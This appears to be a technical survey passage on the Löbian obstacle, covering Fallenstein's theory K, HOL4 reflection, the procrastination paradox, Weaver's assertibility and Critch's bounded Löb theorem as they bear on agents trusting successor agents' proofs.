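K's axioms refer to K's own proofs, which usually causes problems, but an induction shows that these axioms are true whatever number κ stands for.

1. Let κ be 0. Every axiom of the schema begins with "if κ > 0", which is false, so the axiom is true. The axioms of PA are true as well.
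2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. Take any φ(κ) that K proves. Theorems follow logically from the axioms, so φ(κ) is true when κ is n. In other words, φ(n) is true. Since κ is n + 1, this is exactly φ(κ − 1), so the axiom for φ is true.

K is therefore sound for every value of κ, and it does not need any assumption about ZF to be consistent.

Löb's theorem applies to φ only if K proves □_K φ → φ, and K does not prove this for every φ. If φ does not mention κ, the schema gives only "if κ > 0 and K proves φ, then φ". K cannot remove the condition by proving κ > 0, because all its axioms are also true when κ is 0. When φ is ⊥, the schema gives "if κ > 0, then K is consistent", which K can prove without proving Con(K).

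Adding the axiom κ > 0 to K would only move the problem to the enlarged theory, which proves that K is consistent but not that it is consistent itself. Adding κ > 10 similarly gives a theory with a fixed reserve of trust, like a robot that starts ten levels up the tower. Leaving κ unspecified, as K does, avoids using up any of the reserve from one robot to the next.

Suppose the builder wants to keep the tunnel open and takes only actions for which K proves "if I do this, the tunnel stays open for κ steps". Its robot follows the same rule. The builder wants to prove that launching the robot satisfies the rule.

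1. If κ is 0, the tunnel has to stay open for no steps at all, so there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the builder checks directly that the tunnel stays open during the single step the launch takes.
3. The builder knows from the robot's code that if the robot then does b, K proves "if the robot does b, the tunnel stays open for κ steps".
4. By the schema, if the robot does b, the tunnel stays open for κ − 1 steps. If the robot does nothing, the tunnel stays open by the usual assumption about the default outcome.
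5. The launch step and the following κ − 1 steps make κ steps in total.

The builder has proved what its rule requires, so it may launch the robot. The robot can use the same argument to launch a robot of its own. Trusting the next generation lowers κ by one, but by then the tunnel has to survive one fewer step, so the two reductions cancel.

Someone who accepts the induction above can draw the stronger conclusion that the tunnel stays open forever. K's theorems hold for every value of κ, so the tunnel stays open for any number of steps.

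The method works only if the goal becomes trivial when κ is 0. A goal that does not mention κ has to be restated. For example, keeping a cable intact permanently becomes keeping it intact for κ steps. The construction also does not secure naturalistic trust, in which an agent treats an outside prover's output like its own proofs. If the prover announces a theorem φ of K without showing the proof, a K robot can conclude φ only on the condition that κ > 0.

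### Believing each case and believing all of them

All these constructions rely on the difference between proving every case of a claim and proving the general claim. Herreshoff's robots even disprove a general claim while proving every case of it. They prove for each number 0, 1, 2, and so on that it does not code a contradiction in ZF, but they also prove that some number does. No single proof can combine infinitely many cases, so the robots never reach a contradiction, but their beliefs cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers.

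The robots in Fallenstein's sound line believe each case and leave the general claim open, so they don't hold the false general belief. This is much better for a builder that cares about truth, but it still limits planning. Robot 0 can approve robot 1, and robot 1 will be able to approve robot 2, but Fallenstein notes that PA cannot prove that every robot in the line will be able to approve the next. To promise before launch that the line will never stall, a builder would need to reason in a stronger theory than its robots do.

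A K robot can't close the gap by adding a rule to K that infers "φ(n) for every n" from a proof of φ(κ), even though whatever it proves about κ is true for every number. K proves "if κ > 0, then K is consistent". With the rule built into K, the robot could replace κ by 1 and conclude that K is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the new K would then be inconsistent. The induction that justified K also fails for the new K, because it established truth for one value of κ at a time, starting from 0, and the rule uses all the values at once.

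A designer reasoning outside K can safely make the inference that the robot can't. Fallenstein's constructions therefore give a human designer reason to expect every robot in the line to stay safe, although each robot can prove only a bounded or case-by-case version of that conclusion.

### An implementation in HOL4

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar brought a related idea, which they call model polymorphism, to the theorem prover HOL4. They intended it for systems that can replace themselves. They distinguished "outer HOL", the logic in which they work, from "inner HOL", the copy of that logic they describe within it. They wanted a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

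The soundness proof Fallenstein and Kumar relied on shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms. A model gives each symbol a meaning, but in an arbitrary model "safe" might mean something unrelated to what the builder intended. They therefore built a model in which each inner symbol means the same as its outer counterpart, and defined a function that copies outer objects into it. Their software works through a formula from its smallest parts up, proving that the inner version of each part has the same meaning as the outer one. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, and because the meanings match, φ is also true outside it.

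The software can do this for any proposition that does not mention the collection of sets used to build the model, since that collection cannot contain a copy of itself. The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof scripts.

The large-cardinal assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which guarantees that there is a large enough model. Such a cardinal is an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets.

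Assuming one inaccessible cardinal lets outer HOL trust proofs in inner HOL, but those proofs cannot use the same assumption to trust further proofs. If outer HOL assumes two inaccessible cardinals, it can trust proofs that assume one. In general, assuming n + 1 of them lets it trust proofs that assume n, a pattern similar to the tower.

Fallenstein and Kumar left the number open, as K does, so that the line can continue. Let C(t) mean roughly that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Their main example is an operating system that may install a new version of itself, including a new mechanism for choosing later versions. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only after receiving a proof in inner HOL of "for every t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v)".

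Outer HOL can conclude from the existence of such a proof that "for every t, if C(t + 1), then Safe(t, v)". This raises the requirement on the cardinals by one. But the original system is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it might install is safe for t updates, so the number of updates also rises by one. Once the designers check directly that the original version v₀ is safe before any update, they can conclude "for every t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v₀)". The system requires the same kind of statement of its replacements, so a later version can use the same argument.

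Someone still has to believe C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a suitable model if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of infinity with endlessly many inaccessible cardinals below it. Set theorists often study this assumption, but it is far stronger than anything needed to reason about an operating system's files, so a sceptic could fairly ask why a safety proof for software should depend on it. Fallenstein and Kumar use the assumption only to supply models, and they point out that a single inaccessible cardinal is already more than one model of HOL requires.

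"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" implements the reflection principle and its extension to C(t), but leaves a working self-modifying system to future work. The theorem prover Milawa already lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that the new checker accepts only sentences the old one could also have proved. This requirement is much like the test Yudkowsky sketched in 2004. A HOL version could instead require a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. The new checker could then prove more than the old one, which Milawa's test does not allow.

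### The button nobody presses

An agent can trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent that wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. Pressing the button seems the obvious choice because it achieves the goal at once.

But the agent could reason, "If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have found a proof that it will still be pressed later. Either way, someone will press it, so I can safely wait." The agent waits and reasons the same way at every later step, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do a task later.

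Each step of this argument seems reasonable, and the mistake is visible only in the whole line of robots. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces it to the assumption that each agent in an endless line considers the next agent's logic sound. Robot n's belief that the button will be pressed depends on robot n + 1's belief, which depends on robot n + 2's, and so on, but none of these beliefs depends on any robot pressing it.

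Herreshoff's robots never press the button, yet they don't contradict themselves. Robot n knows from the code of robot n + 1 that robot n + 1 will press the button unless Rₙ₊₁ proves that a later robot will. Since Rₙ proves that Rₙ₊₁ is sound, robot n concludes that some robot after it will press the button, and waits. The conclusion is false, but it can hold in a nonstandard model, where a robot with one of the extra numbers presses the button after all the ordinary robots have waited. Yudkowsky calls the theorem about nonstandard models the Procrastination Theorem.

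Robots that reason in sound theories cannot all wait in this way, because the first one to wait would need a proof of a false sentence, and sound theories don't prove false sentences. The robots in Fallenstein's sound line also lack the trust that the argument requires. Robot n can rely on a proof in Rₙ₊₁ that something will never happen, but not on a proof that someone will eventually press the button. It therefore cannot use this argument to justify waiting, so it presses the button.

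In a line of one-consistent theories, the robots trust one another about what will eventually happen. Suppose that each robot searches for a proof that a later robot will press the button. It waits if it finds one, and presses the button itself if it reaches a time limit first. If every robot waited, robot 0 would have proved the false claim that a later robot will press the button, but a one-consistent theory never proves false claims of this kind. So at least one robot must reach its limit without finding a proof and press the button.

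With K, the goal must be that someone presses the button within κ steps. If a robot waits, it can rely on its successor's proof only for a press within κ − 1 steps. Adding the step spent waiting gives κ steps, which meets the goal if κ is greater than 0. If κ is 0, no time remains and waiting fails. K cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so the robot has no proof that it may wait. Pressing the button immediately works for every κ, including 0.

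| Construction | What a robot trusts about the next theory | Are the theories sound? | Can every robot leave the button to the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive descent | All its theorems | No, they are inconsistent | Yes |
| Herreshoff's condition | All its theorems | No, though consistent if ZF is | Yes |
| Fallenstein's sound line | Claims that every number passes a computable test | Yes, if ZFC is consistent | No |
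| The constant κ | All its theorems, with κ lowered by one | Yes, for every κ | No |

The paradox also arises outside formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares say that it affects, in almost the same form, the system of probabilities that Christiano and his colleagues developed to avoid the Löbian obstacle. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* recreates it for agents that consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device.

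An agent that reasons in ZFC and cannot prove its successor sound avoids this problem, because it cannot justify waiting and so presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

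## Acting on a proof without claiming that all proofs are true

The endless lines of robots all needed specially constructed theories. A builder could instead keep an ordinary theory and change the rule it uses to decide when to act. The original rule requires a proof that the action achieves the goal, but perhaps it should be enough to know that such a proof exists.

### A proof on someone else's screen

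In *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Weaver explains the difficulty for a layperson using the example of someone who wants to build a spaceship but must first be sure that it won't blow up. They have an idea for a proof, but the details are tedious, so they write a program to fill them in and check them. The program, which they have proved correct, reports success. They then know that a proof exists, but if they reason within a fixed theory, they cannot conclude from this that the ship won't blow up. To reach that conclusion, they have to go through the proof line by line, even though they already know that every line will pass.

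The same thing happens to a tunnel robot that reasons in PA and finds a theorem prover. The robot establishes that the prover also uses PA and makes no mistakes. The prover's screen shows a lemma A that would help with the props. The robot can prove □_PA A, but by Löb's theorem it cannot infer A from this unless it can prove A without the screen. It therefore lacks naturalistic trust, because it treats proofs in its own memory differently from proofs in the world around it.

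A single agent can have this problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes an agent that has a short proof that φ is provable, and even a program that would certainly produce the proof of φ, but that proof is too long to write out. A PA robot can face this situation with the valve that opens at the end of a Goodstein countdown. If the gauge shows a tower of a trillion 2s, the usual proof that the valve will open has a separate stage for each layer of exponents. The robot knows that this proof exists, but it is not allowed to act on that knowledge. It lacks reflective trust, since it cannot approve an action on the grounds that its own reasoning would approve it.

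### The thesis advisor's theorem

Fallenstein wrote *Naturalistic trust among AIs* during a MIRI workshop in December 2013 to explain why the robot's caution might be reasonable. In the story, a young mathematician recommends a surprising theorem to a colleague, who asks for the proof. The mathematician heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, and she has established that her advisor reasons exactly as she does and states only theorems the advisor has checked beyond doubt. The colleague asks for the advisor's proof and learns that the advisor heard the theorem from her own advisor.

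In this world, history has no beginning, and the chain of advisors goes back forever. Each advisor made sure that the previous one used the same standards, then cited that advisor as proof of the theorem. None of them proved it in any other way. This doesn't trouble the young mathematician because, as she sees it, infinitely many people have proved the theorem, each by citing a different advisor.

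Fallenstein concludes that a reasoner may accept a theorem from an equal, but only if a finite number of such handovers lead back to someone who proved it. Something therefore has to decrease at each step back along the chain. In the tower of theories, this is mathematical strength, but Fallenstein hoped to find something that would matter less to lose.

Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that the problem arises only in infinitely large worlds. Fallenstein agreed that the real world is probably finite but replied that PA and ZFC can describe infinite ones. If a theory allowed the advisors' reasoning, we could write their story out as a formal proof of 0 = 1. For example, let PA* be PA plus the soundness schema for PA* itself, "if PA* proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem shows that PA* is inconsistent, and the advisors' story, with PA* as their shared theory, is another way to derive the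 same contradiction.

One reader pointed out that the chain is harmless if it begins with an advisor who proves things directly, because everyone later can trust their predecessor. A builder cannot use this arrangement because it has to trust its successors, and an endless line of successors has no last member who must prove things directly.

Another reader asked about a machine that writes "a proof of X exists" on its disk, shuts down, and finds the note when it restarts. The machine may have written the note on Friday only because it remembered knowing X on Thursday, or someone else may have put the note there without a proof. A machine that relies on its memory therefore needs much the same trust as one that relies on a stranger's screen.

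### Counting the layers

Weaver suggested a simple rule for the theorem prover, though he did not think it sufficient by itself. Safe(b) means "action b is safe", and □ means provability in the agent's own theory. The agent may do b if it proves Safe(b), □Safe(b), □□Safe(b), and so on for any number of boxes.

The robot in front of the screen can now act. Suppose it has proved A → Safe(b). By D1 and D2, it can combine this with □A to prove □Safe(b), which satisfies the new rule. If the prover has shown only that A is provable, the same argument gives □□Safe(b), which is also enough.

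The robot never claims that □A implies A, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. If PA is sound, the relaxed rule still permits only actions that PA proves safe. If PA proves □□Safe(b), then □□Safe(b) is true, so PA also proves □Safe(b), and by the same reasoning it proves Safe(b). The robot could eventually have found an ordinary proof of Safe(b), but the rule lets it act without searching for one.

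Fallenstein and Yudkowsky both saw a difficulty that can arise if the prover also follows the relaxed standard and displays A as soon as it has proved A, □A, □□A or A preceded by any larger number of boxes. If the prover shows the number of boxes along with A, the robot adds one and proceeds. Without the number, the robot learns only that A is provable with n boxes for some n, but the rule requires a particular n.

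The number is the decreasing quantity that the advisors lacked. A prover that accepts A because another screen showed it with the number 1,584 must display at least 1,585. Anyone who sees 1,585 can follow the chain back to a direct proof within 1,585 handovers. All the provers along the way can use PA.

The builder might try to avoid needing the number by relaxing the rule again, so that the agent may do b whenever it proves E(b), the sentence "for some n, Safe(b) is provable with n boxes". But a prover that follows this rule gives the builder only □E(b), and the builder needs E(b). A proof that some number exists does not have to reveal which number it is, so the builder cannot simply extract the number from □E(b).

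Löb's theorem blocks the step from □E(b) to E(b), and likewise from □C(b) to C(b) for any other condition C that both agents use. An agent that wants to rely on others who follow the same rule needs to prove □C(b) → C(b) before it knows which b they will choose. By Löb's theorem, it then proves C(b) for every b. For instance, the diagonal lemma lets us define C(b) to mean "b is safe, or C(b) is provable". The thesis advisors accept theorems by the same standard. Under this definition, □C(b) → C(b) holds automatically, so the agent approves both repairing the tunnel and collapsing it.

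### Two puzzles that counting does not solve

Even when the number of boxes is known, the relaxed rule doesn't permit some actions that seem clearly justified. Suppose the spaceship's builder can prove that if the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers) is true, the ship won't blow up, and that if it is false, there is a proof that the ship won't blow up. If A stands for "the ship won't blow up", the builder has proved "A or □A". A proof of either half alone would permit the launch, but the builder has neither, so the ship stays on the ground. Weaver credits Cameron Freer with this version of the puzzle.

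General statements raise another puzzle. A PA robot can prove ∀m □G(m) but not ∀m G(m), and the relaxed rule accepts □∀m G(m), which differs from both. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a theory could be designed to prove ∀n A(n) whenever it proves ∀n □A(n). Weaver answers that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". For each n, either n codes no such proof, and the theory can prove this by calculation, or n does code one, and the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. This argument can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves ∀n □A(n). If it also proved ∀n A(n), it would prove its own consistency.

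Weaver uses an example to argue against letting the agent ignore boxes altogether. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", and the agent would be acting on the assumption that PA is inconsistent.

### Assertibility

Weaver's fuller solution adds the notion of assertibility to the theory. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, meaning a proof in the everyday sense of a completely convincing argument. This argument need not be a formal proof in any particular theory. Weaver writes a box for "is assertible", but this report writes Jφ for "φ is assertible" to distinguish it from □_B φ.

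Under the axioms for J, "φ and ψ" is assertible exactly when both are, and "φ or ψ" exactly when at least one is. If some φ(n) is assertible, so is "for some n, φ(n)". "For every n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when each φ(n) is. If φ → ψ and φ are assertible, so is ψ. The axioms also include a schema called capture, φ → Jφ. Weaver justifies it by stipulating that a proof must be recognisable as a proof, so anyone who has proved φ can easily show that φ is provable.

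The reverse schema, Jφ → φ, is missing because Weaver considers it circular. This makes assertibility different from both truth and formal provability:

| Law | Truth | Provability in B | Assertibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| If φ, then φ has the property | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| If φ has the property, then φ | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |
| If every φ(n) has it, then so does "for every n, φ(n)" | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
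| B can consistently apply it to all of B's own sentences | No | Yes | Yes |

The logic is intuitionistic, so "φ or not φ", the law of excluded middle, is not automatically a theorem. Weaver keeps the law for ordinary sentences of arithmetic but drops it for sentences that contain J. He argues that supposed proofs can refer to one another in a circle, so that the validity of each depends on the others, and that there may then be no fact about whether they are valid.

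A version of the liar paradox shows why both omissions matter. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ is not assertible". If λ holds, then λ is not assertible, but capture makes it assertible. This is a contradiction, so the theory proves "not λ". With ordinary truth in place of assertibility, the paradox would continue, since "not λ" would imply that λ is true after all. Here it stops, and the theory cannot conclude that λ isn't assertible, only that if it were, ⊥ would be too.

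If we added Jλ → λ to the theory, "not λ" would give "not Jλ", which is λ itself, so the theory would be inconsistent. If we added "Jλ or not Jλ", the theory would prove J⊥. If λ is assertible, then "not λ" is also assertible, by capture, and so is ⊥. If "not Jλ" holds, then so does λ, which contradicts "not λ", and anything follows, including J⊥.

Excluded middle and capture together imply that, for every sentence of ordinary arithmetic, either the sentence or its negation is assertible. This includes sentences nobody has settled, such as the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The "perfect justification" may therefore be one that no agent has.

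### How the theory verifies itself

Let T be a theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. The builder's theory B consists of T, the axioms for J, induction and logic for the larger language, and one further axiom. This jump axiom states that all the others are assertible. B can now prove, as a single theorem about all its sentences, that whatever B proves is assertible:

1. The jump axiom makes every other axiom assertible.
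2. The jump axiom is itself a theorem of B, so it is assertible by capture.
3. Take any proof in B. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines φ and φ → ψ. If both of those are assertible, then so is ψ.
4. By induction along the proof, the last line is assertible.

So B proves □_B φ → Jφ for all φ at once. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each n, B proves that n does not code a contradiction in B, so each of these statements is assertible. Therefore the general statement is assertible too. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because B proves J Con(B) but does not prove Con(B).

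The new rule lets an agent take any action on the basis of Jφ (φ is assertible) that it could take on the basis of φ. The person with the spaceship knows □_B A and concludes JA, so construction can begin. Similarly, "A or □_B A" becomes "JA or JA", which is JA. An agent with this kind of theory can also act on the PA robot's ∀m □G(m). If B proves that every G(m) is provable in B, then every G(m) is assertible, and so is ∀m G(m). The rule does not let the agent drop boxes inside an implication, so the dangerous sentence about PA's consistency remains harmless.

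Weaver also proves that the rule is safe to follow if T is sound. In that case, B proves no false sentence of arithmetic, either on its own or with any number of J's in front of it. The proof builds a set of sentences to count as false in stages, and checks that no axiom enters the set and no inference leads into it. Consistency of T would not be enough, because if T is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", then B proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and an agent could justify anything.

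The builder gets less from this than the phrase "verifies its own soundness" suggests. Weaver observes that any structure in which T's axioms hold also satisfies B's axioms if we let J apply to every sentence. So B, if consistent, cannot prove that any given sentence is not assertible, even 0 = 1. B can prove that an action is assertibly safe, but it cannot rule out that every action is. The reason to think J separates safe actions from dangerous ones is Weaver's second theorem, which he proves outside B by assuming that T is sound. A human designer may well accept that assumption, but the builder has only the rule it was given and no proof that following the rule leads to safe results.

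### Sending a robot that acts

In the spaceship and screen cases, somebody has already proved a particular conclusion. Approving a robot before launch is harder, as Weaver acknowledges, because the builder has to endorse every judgement the robot might make.

Suppose the builder and the robot both act on proofs of "if I do b, then J(G)", where G is the goal. The builder knows that if the robot does b, then B proves b → J(G). In that case b → J(G) is assertible by B's theorem about itself, and b is assertible by capture. The builder therefore concludes JJ(G), which has one more J than its rule allows.

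B cannot remove the extra J. If B proved JJ(⊥) → J(⊥), it would also prove □_B J(⊥) → J(⊥), since whatever B proves is assertible. By Löb's theorem, B would then prove J(⊥), which Weaver's safety theorem rules out when T is sound. Assertibility solves the puzzles about finished proofs, but Löb's theorem still applies to the condition for acting.

Weaver therefore lets the number of J's fall from builder to robot. If the builder may act on nine J's in front of G and the robot only on eight, the builder's argument works. The robot can then launch another that may act only on seven. They all reason in the same theory and differ only in their rules for acting. After nine launches, the last robot has to prove G itself.

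For an endless line of robots, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms stating that each is one greater than the next. Robot i acts on proofs with κᵢ J's in front of G. Any finite collection of these axioms holds for ordinary numbers if κ₁ is large enough, so adding them does not make a consistent theory inconsistent. But no ordinary numbers satisfy all of the axioms at once, because a list of ordinary numbers cannot decrease forever. Fallenstein's theory K avoids this problem because its axioms are true for every ordinary value of its single κ.

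The endless version also has the thesis advisors' problem. Because the κᵢ never run out, as the nine J's do, nobody has to achieve the goal, and each robot can satisfy its rule by activating the next. Weaver requires a proof that an activated robot will do something, but activating another robot counts. He also assumes without proof that versions of his two theorems hold for the enlarged theory.

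He did not present this as a final answer. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he said he felt that the current description of the problem was missing something essential. He preferred Fallenstein's approach, which uses a constant κ, to his own.

### Soundness as a relation to the world

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the builder was looking for the wrong thing. The symbols of a formal theory have no meaning of their own. To reason about a tunnel, an agent needs a map from its formulas to props, pumps and rock, and its theory is sound only relative to such a map. Rules for manipulating symbols cannot guarantee that the map is right. The post gives the example of a chess program that does not know about castling, which will reach false conclusions about some games even if its deductions are flawless.

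The post connects this with David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no purely logical argument justifies our expectations about the consequences of our actions. It treats the belief that an agent holds from outside its logic as an assumption of this kind, which experience can test. When a conclusion turns out false, the agent can revise its logic, its map or its confidence, and it can learn which parts of its logic work in which situations.

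The post had claimed that writing down an agent's belief in the soundness of its logic L as an axiom would make the theory inconsistent. One reader replied in the comments that an agent with this belief is in effect using a stronger logic, L′. It can trust agents that use L but not agents that share its trust in L, so it cannot trust itself. The reader pointed out that "L is sound" is a harmless axiom that takes the agent one level up the tower, and that the contradiction comes from "L together with this belief is sound". The post's author accepted the correction.

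The author answered that the builder doesn't need to care what the robot believes. The robot could even have inconsistent beliefs, provided it hands over only valid proofs in L. The builder and the robot would both believe that L is sound, and both would accept only proofs in L.

This works for a theorem-proving assistant, and the builder can also approve a robot that acts only on proofs in L. But before that robot can build another, it has to prove in L that the launch is safe, and L cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If the robot may also use the belief that L is sound, it acts on more than proofs in L, and the builder's belief no longer covers it. The belief therefore lets the builder approve one generation of robots, but does not let those robots approve the next.

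Much of the remaining exchange was about the word "trust". The author thought that a definition under which an agent fails to trust itself must be a bad definition. The reader took trust to mean relying on another agent for critical tasks, and regarded the failure as a fault in the agents. He repeatedly asked how the proposed agent would behave differently, but did not get a design. When he later returned to the discussion, he regretted insisting on his definition, and noted that the original draft claims only that Löb's theorem seems, on a naive view, to be an obstacle.

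The post is right that no theorem can justify an agent's reliance on its own reasoning, and that agents must rely on it anyway. Löb's theorem does not make that reliance irrational. But a PA robot has trouble inferring A from □_PA A even when A is about numbers and nobody disputes what the symbols mean, so the builder's difficulty does not come from the mapping between symbols and physical things like rock. The commenter is therefore right to object that a builder that must justify a launch by a theorem still faces this difficulty.

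A builder could give up that requirement and accept whatever an agent that reasons the same way accepts. No theorem forbids this policy, because it is not a claim inside any theory. Checking the policy against experience would help a chess program, which can lose some games and keep playing, but a robot that brings down the roof cannot try again. The young mathematician and her advisors follow the same policy, and *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* has no condition that would ensure someone in the chain does the proof.

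## Limited proofs, weaker logics and degrees of belief

A builder can also avoid the twelve-line proof by limiting the length of proofs, weakening the arithmetic, dropping a derivability condition or replacing certainty with probability. How much trust it gains depends on the method, and some methods gain it very little.

### Proofs below a fixed length

A robot with a finite memory will never find a proof longer than some limit, say a trillion symbols, so its builder only has to trust proofs within that limit. Let □[n] φ mean that R has a proof of φ with at most n symbols. For any particular number n and any sentence φ, R proves □[n] φ → φ. Only finitely many strings have at most n symbols, so R can check each of them as it would a single proof.

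If B and R are both PA, the builder can therefore trust every proof the robot has room for, and the robot can still use all of the builder's mathematics. Löb's argument fails because the proof of □[n] φ → φ is longer than n symbols, so the builder's trust does not cover any proof that relies on this implication.

Checking every string is infeasible, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives more than 10¹⁶⁹ strings of length 100. Much shorter arguments exist. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) reports a 1986 result by Pavel Pudlák about the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in T has n symbols or fewer". For a large class of theories, T itself proves this sentence, and the length of the proof is at most a fixed power of n. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given length. Since a proof with n symbols contains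 no sentence longer than n symbols, PA can then show that every line of a short proof is true.

Such proofs also have a minimum length. Friedman and Pudlák showed that, for some ε greater than 0, every such proof in T has at least n^ε symbols. Urquhart (2018) pointed out in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, that Pudlák raised this bound in 1987 to n/(log n)², up to a constant factor. Nelson was a mathematician who doubted that PA is consistent, and Urquhart was replying to a question about the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = S0 shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. By Pudlák's bound, a proof of this claim in PA needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰/1000², or about 2⁹⁸⁰, symbols, which is too many for anyone to write down. Yet ZF proves that PA is consistent in an argument that fits into a textbook, and this covers proofs of every length. So a builder that reasons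 in a stronger theory than its robot can establish with a short proof what a PA builder can establish only in principle.

The length of the proof needed to justify trust also matters for a line of robots. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes n² symbols to justify trust in proofs of n symbols. A builder with room for 10¹⁶ symbols can approve a robot with room for 10⁸. That robot can approve one with room for 10⁴, which can approve one with room for 100. All of them reason in PA, but the proof length available to each robot shrinks, like the levels of the tower. Pudlák's lower bound, n/(log n)², does not by itself force this decline, because it is smaller than n.

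### Short proofs in a stronger theory

With a limit on proof length, a builder can trust a robot whose theory R is stronger than the builder's own. If R is consistent, a PA builder can check every string up to the limit and confirm that none is a proof of a contradiction in R. In the register game, if R proved a false W(m, n) in a million symbols, it would also have a proof of a contradiction not much longer than that. A builder that has ruled out proofs of contradictions up to that length can therefore rely on the robot's answer.

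The difficulty is again the length of the proof, which is exponential in n if the builder has to check every string. Freund and Pakhomov found a natural case where the length is only a power of n. They add to PA an axiom called slow consistency, which says that for every x, if a certain very fast-growing function has a value at x, then IΣₓ is consistent. The function has a value at every x, but PA can prove neither this nor slow consistency. PA with the new axiom is therefore strictly stronger than PA, but PA still has proofs of that length that the stronger theory yields no contradiction within n symbols.

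Pudlák conjectured that the same does not hold for PA plus Con(PA), the more obvious way to strengthen a robot, but the question is still open. A proof of his conjecture would also settle the best-known open problem in computer science, by showing that P is not equal to NP, so nobody expects one soon.

### A limit that varies

So far the builder has known the limit n before launch. If the robot will instead learn its limit on arrival, or if a later robot will have more memory, the builder needs one theorem that covers every limit, and the obstacle from Löb's theorem returns.

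Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved the bounded form of the theorem to which the author of the post about the car referred. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that a program can compute and that grows fast enough with k. If R proves

for every k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number K such that R proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

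For example, let p(k) be "if we remove all the props, the tunnel will stay open for k days", and let f(k) be k. A builder might want to prove that whenever the robot has a proof of p(k) with at most k symbols, p(k) is true. If the builder proves this for all k at once, and the robot's theory contains the builder's, then both can prove that the tunnel will stay open without props for any large enough number of days.

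Critch's proof follows Löb's but counts the symbols in proofs. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) that R proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The second limit, g(k), grows faster than the logarithm of k but sufficiently slowly compared with f(k).

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. R can prove that this proof exists, using somewhat more symbols. Put together, the two give a proof of p(k), and for large k it has at most f(k) symbols.
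2. By the builder's trust, p(k) follows. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is ψ(k) itself, so R has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
3. The general proof in step 2 has some fixed number of symbols, N. To turn it into a proof of ψ(k) for one particular k, R only has to insert k, which takes about log k symbols. The result has at most about 2N + log k symbols, which is less than g(k) once k is large enough.
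4. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, R can prove this for all large k, and by step 2 it proves p(k).

Variable and fixed limits differ at step 3. With a fixed limit n, the proof of □[n] φ → φ grows with n and is always too long to be covered by the trust it establishes. A single proof for all k has a fixed length, so once k is large enough, the proof falls below the limit and the builder ends up endorsing it too.

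The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than a certain threshold, which depends on how much longer a proof gets when R describes it from inside. Critch argues that in an efficient proof system this increase is roughly proportional, so f(k) only has to grow faster than log k. Writing k takes about log k symbols, so with a limit below the threshold the robot can say little about k. A builder that wants general trust therefore cannot avoid the theorem by choosing a slightly smaller limit. It can avoid the theorem by fixing the largest k in advance, with the drawback that Pudlák's results describe.

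### Two programs that wait for each other

Critch proved the theorem for a situation where its conclusion is welcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so the standard analysis predicts that both will defect.

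Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. The program FairBot searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each search seems to depend on the other, which suggests that both will run out and both programs will defect. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

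For large k, both programs cooperate. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k". The code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true, and R can prove this for all k at once. By the bounded theorem, R proves p(k) for all large k, so the programs find the proof and cooperate.

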